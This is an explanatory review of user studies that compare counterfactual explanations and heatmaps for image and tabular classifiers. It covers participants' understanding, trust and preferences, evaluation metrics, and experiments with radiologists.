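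Regulators usually care about how a system treats many people. Bordt and colleagues argue that a regulator who wants to know whether a classifier is fair should measure fairness directly. An attribution of zero for race does not show that the classifier is fair. Explanations are more useful afterwards, for finding out why a classifier is unfair. A few examples chosen by the company would be particularly weak evidence, because it has so much freedom in choosing them.

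Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. This requirement applies from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to those built into certain regulated products. Article 86 gives people affected by some high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Günther and colleagues suggest that explanation cards could help with both articles, but the technical standards for complying with Article 13 are still being developed.

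People affected by a decision need different explanations depending on whether they want to contest it or change it. To contest a bank's refusal, an applicant needs to know what data the bank used and which factors counted most against them, including those they can't change. To get a different decision, they need several realistic options and a list of what must stay the same.

Unlike both, a patient wants a correct diagnosis and has no use for advice on how to get a different prediction. A picture of the same mole with paler pigment might help them understand why the app raised an alarm, but the only sensible response is to have a doctor examine the mole.

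## Experiments on what users learn from each explanation

People should understand a classifier better from counterfactuals than from heatmaps if only counterfactuals show them why a region matters. Mertes and colleagues tested this with their chest X-ray classifier, comparing counterfactual images from their own method with two kinds of heatmap, LIME and LRP.

The experiment had 118 participants, recruited online, of whom only eight had any experience in health care. Each was randomly assigned one of the three explanations and saw 12 X-rays. A slider gradually turned the X-ray into its counterfactual or faded in the heatmap. Participants first gave their own diagnosis, because people in a pilot study had tended to project their own reasoning onto the classifier. They then predicted whether the classifier's output would be "pneumonia" or "healthy", and then saw the actual output. The classifier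 misclassified six of the 12 X-rays, so someone who diagnosed every patient correctly and assumed the classifier's output would match would have scored only 50%.

The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's answers far better than the other two. Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group, was 1.47 compared with the LRP group and 1.55 compared with the LIME group. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.5 means that the average person in the higher-scoring group did better than about 93% of the other group.

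Participants also described in their own words what the classifier relied on. Here the counterfactual group was ahead of the LRP group by 0.85 and the LIME group by 0.66. A good answer mentioned opacity, the cloudy white areas that indicate pneumonia. People who had seen heatmaps often named parts of the body instead, and one listed "the spine, heart, abdomen, and the armpits".

Mertes and colleagues think this is because clouding and its absence occur in the same parts of the lungs, so a heatmap marks much the same region for either prediction. But they had also removed the negative values, which had confused people in the pilot study, from both heatmaps. This made the heatmaps easier to read and removed their only information about whether a region counted for or against the prediction.

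### Whether the counterfactual gives away the answer

A counterfactual always moves towards the opposite class. If the slider makes the lungs clearer, the classifier's output must have been "pneumonia", and if it makes them cloudier, the output must have been "healthy". A participant who noticed this could predict nearly every output without knowing how much clouding leads the classifier to output "pneumonia" or when it makes mistakes. The feedback after each X-ray would have made the pattern easier to notice.

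Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, give an extreme example of this problem, in which a heatmap for a bird detector always highlights the top half of the picture when the detector finds a bird and the bottom half when it doesn't. People could use the heatmap to predict the detector's output perfectly without learning how the detector recognises birds.

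Mertes and colleagues don't treat this as a flaw. They suggest that counterfactuals did better partly because adding or removing opacity shows how much opacity the classifier detected. But someone using the classifier would normally see its prediction anyway, so inferring it from the explanation is of little use. A better test of understanding would be to remove the explanation and ask participants to predict the classifier's decisions on new X-rays, which this experiment didn't do.

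The written descriptions are less vulnerable to this problem because participants gave them after the prediction task, so they are probably the better guide to what people learned. The advantage for counterfactuals was only about half as large in these descriptions. Even so, the researchers assumed that the classifier relied on opacity because its training labels were about opacity, and they didn't check this separately.

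### Finding biases that the researchers had planted

Another way to avoid the problem is to ask people which attributes the classifier uses. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, did this with computer-drawn pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs moved towards the middle of its body, and Stretchy has the same pair moved outwards.

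In some pictures the legs were in between those of the two types, and the animal's colour gave a clue, since Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Block shape was also correlated with the animal's type, but only when the legs already made the answer obvious. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to its type.

Because software drew the pictures, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and see how the classifier responded. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of predictions, compared with 7.1% for the animal's colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for the background. Changing the colour also shifted the logit in a fairly consistent direction, whereas changing the background had an essentially random effect. The correct answers were therefore that legs, colour and shape were relevant, and background and posture were not.

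The researchers collected responses from 240 people with academic degrees and analysed 192, excluding those whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding. Each participant saw one of three displays. The simplest was a grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by the classifier's confidence about each animal. Each row of the counterfactual display showed one animal changing gradually as the classifier's logit for it rose or fell. The third display highlighted regions in several pictures that matched "concepts", which are patterns extracted from the network's internal features.

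| Attribute | Counterfactuals | Sorted grid | Highlighted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Animal's colour (relevant) | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| Average | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals and the sorted grid did not differ significantly. Counterfactuals were significantly better for legs and colour and significantly worse for the background, although the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons before collecting the data.

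The participants' explanations suggest why colour was hard to spot in the grid. Many expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture. One reasoned that colour couldn't matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. In a counterfactual row, the same animal changes colour as the prediction changes, so the viewer doesn't have to notice a tendency across 50 different animals.

The background was misleading because it changed slightly in the counterfactuals. On a scale from 0 to 1, it shifted by an average of 0.045, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Twenty-one people noticed the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. The classifier was an invertible network, so the change did not come from a separate generator. Those 12 people were partly right, because changing the background did occasionally flip a prediction, but they had no way to tell a weak,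 inconsistent effect from an important one.

The study didn't test heatmaps, and the closest thing it tested was the concept display, whose users scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Some complained that when a whole animal was highlighted, they couldn't tell whether the reason was its colour, shape or rotation. This supports the argument that highlighting can't separate attributes that share the same pixels. It is weaker evidence about heatmaps themselves, because heatmaps explain a particular prediction, while the concepts were only loosely related to the classifier's output.

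The advantage of counterfactuals depended on what they were compared with. It was 52 percentage points over the concepts alone, but less than four over a grid that anyone can make by sorting pictures. Mertes and colleagues had neither such a grid nor a group without an explanation, so some of the large difference they found may have come from heatmaps confusing people. If so, counterfactuals would have a smaller advantage over a plain list of X-rays and predictions.

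### When the explanation is no longer there

Goyal and colleagues tested whether people remember what counterfactual explanations teach them once the explanations are gone. They made the counterfactuals by swapping patches between photographs of birds, and they taught 26 graduate students in machine learning to tell pairs of species apart. Each session had nine training photographs and five test photographs, and the students took part in about six sessions on average.

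Students who gave a wrong answer in training received one of three kinds of feedback: a message that the answer was wrong, that message with a Grad-CAM heatmap, or that message with highlights on the parts of two birds that the counterfactual method would swap. They received no feedback or explanations during the test, so neither could reveal the answer.

Students who had seen counterfactuals identified 78.77% of the test birds correctly, compared with 74.29% for Grad-CAM heatmaps and 71.09% for no explanation. The advantage over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level, below the usual 95%. The advantage over Grad-CAM was significant only at 51%, so the experiment gives almost no reason to prefer counterfactuals to heatmaps for teaching people to identify birds. In a smaller test, nine people with no knowledge of machine learning scored 72.4% with counterfactuals and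 61.7% without any explanation.

The counterfactual feedback also marked a second bird, so any benefit may come from seeing two species side by side. SCOUT's paired heatmaps similarly helped people learn to identify warblers. The students were learning about birds rather than the classifier. If the classifier had recognised a species by the branches it sits on, an accurate explanation would have been a poor guide to identifying the bird.

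Im and colleagues tested people's knowledge of the classifier itself, but only with heatmaps. They recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and excluded one, leaving about six in each of seven conditions. Everyone did two tasks, each with 32 worked examples and 12 questions about individual images.

In one task, participants judged which of two models was more likely to be right about a photograph. Both models were supposed to detect buses and trains, but the researchers had trained one on mislabeled photographs of cars, vans and trucks. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring a large rectangle in a photograph would change a model's prediction.

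The researchers generated heatmaps with SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, and designed artificial "oracle" heatmaps to point to the right answer. Some participants saw heatmaps only in the worked examples, and others also saw them in the test questions.

| Heatmap | Where it appeared | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
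| Grad-CAM | Examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle | Examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | Examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After correction for the number of comparisons, none of these scores differed significantly from those of people without heatmaps. With so few people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit. For example, SmoothGrad raised the score for choosing a model by 12 points when it appeared only in the examples. But when it also appeared in the test, the score fell by 19 points, a harm that was very nearly statistically significant.

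In the test for choosing a model, the difference between the two models' oracle heatmaps always indicated the right answer, yet participants were right only 75.6% of the time. People don't always use an answer that an explanation gives away, so participants in the pneumonia experiment may not have done so either. But clearing or clouding lungs are probably easier to interpret than the oracle's patterns, so the doubt about that experiment remains.

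Heatmaps may also have distracted people from simpler patterns. When a model had found no bus or train, blurring the picture never changed its prediction. Five of the six people without heatmaps mentioned this, but only 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did. People with the oracle were more likely to mention that one model mistook cars for buses and trains (41.7%, compared with 16.7% without heatmaps), but they weren't significantly better at choosing between the models.

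*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found a more favorable result for heatmaps. Participants predicted a classifier's output significantly more accurately with heatmaps than without them, though they were still right only 60.7% of the time. According to the paper, heatmaps help least when a classifier has missed an object. A map of the evidence for a class can't show what evidence was missing, but a counterfactual could add it.

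### Satisfaction, trust and understanding

In the pneumonia experiment, participants were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with either heatmap (d = 0.70 compared with LRP and 0.64 compared with LIME). The counterfactual group also felt more relaxed and less angry than the LRP group, and trusted the classifier more. The counterfactual group's trust was not significantly higher than the LIME group's, even though the LIME group was much worse at predicting what the classifier would do. Mertes and colleagues note that the LIME group's trust may not have been justified.

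Understanding a model doesn't guarantee good judgement about whether to use it. In pilot studies for the Peeky and Stretchy experiment, Sixt and colleagues asked people whether a model was fit for use. Some approved a model they knew to be biased, so the researchers dropped the question.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) measured several of these outcomes in one experiment. A model estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten features, such as living area and year of construction. The 236 participants received no explanation, SHAP scores, an ordinary counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. Both counterfactuals described changes that would lower the model's estimate by €50,000, but the ordinary one gave a single value for each feature and the interval one gave a range. Intervals fit Günther and colleagues' view that a counterfactual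 should hold throughout a region.

Participants did three tasks, with different results:

- **Estimating the true price with the model's estimate and explanation in view.** People with intervals made significantly smaller errors than people with no explanation. Those with ordinary counterfactuals or SHAP scores did not.
- **Guessing the model's estimate with neither in view.** No group was significantly better than any other.
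- **Choosing whether to rely on the model or on their own estimate.** People with intervals chose the model significantly more often than people with no explanation, but this difference disappeared when three of the ten features were hidden.

Röber and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than their results support when they say that intervals are clearly superior and improve people's understanding of the model. Only intervals beat having no explanation, but the three types of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another. The price task is also a doubtful measure of understanding, since people could improve their score by staying closer to the model's estimate. The explanations made no detectable difference in the guessing task, which tests understanding more directly.

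Relying on the model was often sensible in this experiment, because people tended to make larger errors when they trusted themselves. But the researchers used only one model and never varied its accuracy, so they can't tell whether intervals help people recognise a good model or just make any model more persuasive.

Earlier experiments also gave mixed results. According to Röber and colleagues, people consistently report that counterfactuals are useful and satisfying, but only some studies have found that they improve measured performance. Warren and colleagues reported one of the more favourable results. In their two experiments, with more than 330 people in total, participants predicted a system's decisions better with counterfactuals than with causal explanations or no explanation.

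In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) also compared counterfactual with causal explanations, but they asked only which ones people preferred. Their 17 participants, recruited through personal contacts, imagined six puzzling situations in an automated home or office. In one, a meeting room was locked. The causal explanation was that it was before 8:30 a.m., and the counterfactual was that the door would be open if it were 8:30 or later.

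Participants did not clearly prefer either causal or counterfactual explanations. On a five-point scale, they rated the wording of causal explanations much higher (4.24, compared with 2.94) but the content of counterfactuals slightly higher (3.65, compared with 3.53). They tended to choose causal explanations when they were short of time and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the system was doing. This fits the view that counterfactuals are better for guiding users than for giving a quick reason. However, the system followed explicit rules, so the causal explanation could state the rule that applied, which is impossible for most image classifiers.

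### Which counterfactuals people prefer

Searching for the nearest counterfactual makes sense only if small changes make good explanations. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested this with loan applications. In a pilot study, 20 people each considered 20 rejected applications and chose between two counterfactuals for each. They preferred the nearer one in 63.81% of cases, versus the 50% expected if distance made no difference.

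Here distance was the sum of the changes, each divided by the range of its feature. The researchers had also calculated a weighted distance,

Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ,

where a larger weight wᵢ means that feature i is harder to change. For example, suppose one option is to raise income by a tenth of its range and another is to reduce the loan by a fifth of its range. Without weights, the raise is nearer. For someone who finds income three times as hard to change as the size of the loan, the distances are 0.3 and 0.2, so the smaller loan is nearer.

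Choudhury and colleagues first chose one set of weights for everybody, which did worse than using no weights. Participants preferred the option with the lower weighted distance in only 36.29% of cases. They disagreed with the researchers and with each other about which changes were difficult. One, for instance, would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than borrowed less. The pilot study used only pairs on which the weighted and unweighted distances disagreed, so its results don't show how well either distance would do on typical pairs.

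A second study, with 41 people over two days, led to a model of how people choose between options. It assumes that people reject any option that changes a feature by more than they find acceptable, and judge options by a distance that weights features differently for each person. The model predicted participants' choices with 84.37% accuracy. A bank could use something similar to offer more suitable advice, but it would first have to ask each applicant a series of questions. Preferring one plan to another also doesn't show that the applicant understands the bank's model or could carry out the plan.

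Researchers compare methods by distance and by other measures. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, checked seven of these measures against the opinions of 167 people. Participants rated 85 counterfactuals for models that predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how overweight a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease. They judged whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the model's prediction seemed accurate.

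Across all the counterfactuals, the trust score was the only measure that correlated significantly with the combined ratings, and the correlation was fairly weak (0.31). The trust score compares an input's distance to examples of its predicted class with its distance to examples of the nearest other class. The number of changed features, the distance from the original and the distance from real data all had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value.

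Several measures correlated negatively with the ratings for mushrooms and mostly positively for weight, while none correlated significantly for heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for weight. This conclusion holds only if they reversed the ratings before calculating the correlations, because 1 was the best score on their scale and 4 was the worst. If they didn't, the preferences would be the opposite. Either way, how a measure correlated with people's ratings in one dataset didn't reliably predict how it would in another.

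Combining the measures didn't help much. Even the best combination for predicting satisfaction in the heart disease data explained only a third of the variation in ratings. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, but a measure could replace asking people only if it were strongly related to their opinions.

These ratings are opinions too, and an explanation can seem plausible but be wrong about the model. A measure can therefore be useful even if its correlation with ratings is low. For example, distance from real data may still help researchers exclude adversarial examples.

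### Experiments with doctors

Most of these participants were not experts, and doctors might use the same explanations differently. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) tested whether heatmaps help radiologists recognise a collapsed lung. The radiologists first saw a chest X-ray with the model's prediction, then a heatmap too.

The heatmaps had almost no effect on diagnosis. The radiologists correctly identified 64% of the collapsed lungs before seeing them and 65% afterwards, a difference of five readings out of 330. They correctly cleared 84% of the other X-rays both times. Grad-CAM didn't improve their answers. With a newer method based on the network's attention patterns, they went from 61% to 64%, well within the margin of error.

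Yet the radiologists rated the newer heatmaps useful in 47% of cases, compared with 39% for Grad-CAM. When the model's prediction was wrong, the gap was wider, at 45% compared with 30%. Those ratings are hard to interpret, because a radiologist might find a heatmap useful when it exposes the mistake or when it makes the mistake more convincing. The paper's title says that the heatmaps improve interpretability, which may be true in the radiologists' opinion, but there is little evidence of it in their diagnoses.

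Few experiments with doctors have directly compared counterfactuals and heatmaps. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists assessed 240 predictions, seeing each once with a traditional feature attribution and once with a counterfactual. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The counterfactual was an animation in which the suspicious feature gradually disappeared, with its own heatmap to help them find the change. The experiment therefore compared one kind of heatmap with a counterfactual plus another heatmap. Higher confidence is helpful only if it occurs for correct predictions and not for mistakes.

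*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The review found that heatmaps and other feature attributions often improve clinicians' opinions of a system, but that the effect on their decisions is less clear. In several studies, explanations that use similar cases or named concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions. By contrast, concepts did poorly in the experiment with Peeky and Stretchy, where software had extracted them and participants had to work out what they meant.

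The evidence in the review is weak. Ud Din and colleagues rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, which would include the comparison with two radiologists. They excluded another 90 papers, mainly because no health professionals had evaluated the explanations. Researchers still tend to publish new methods before testing them with doctors. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), for instance, presents counterfactual images for clinicians who want to understand a model's failures, but leaves for future work whether clinicians find them useful.
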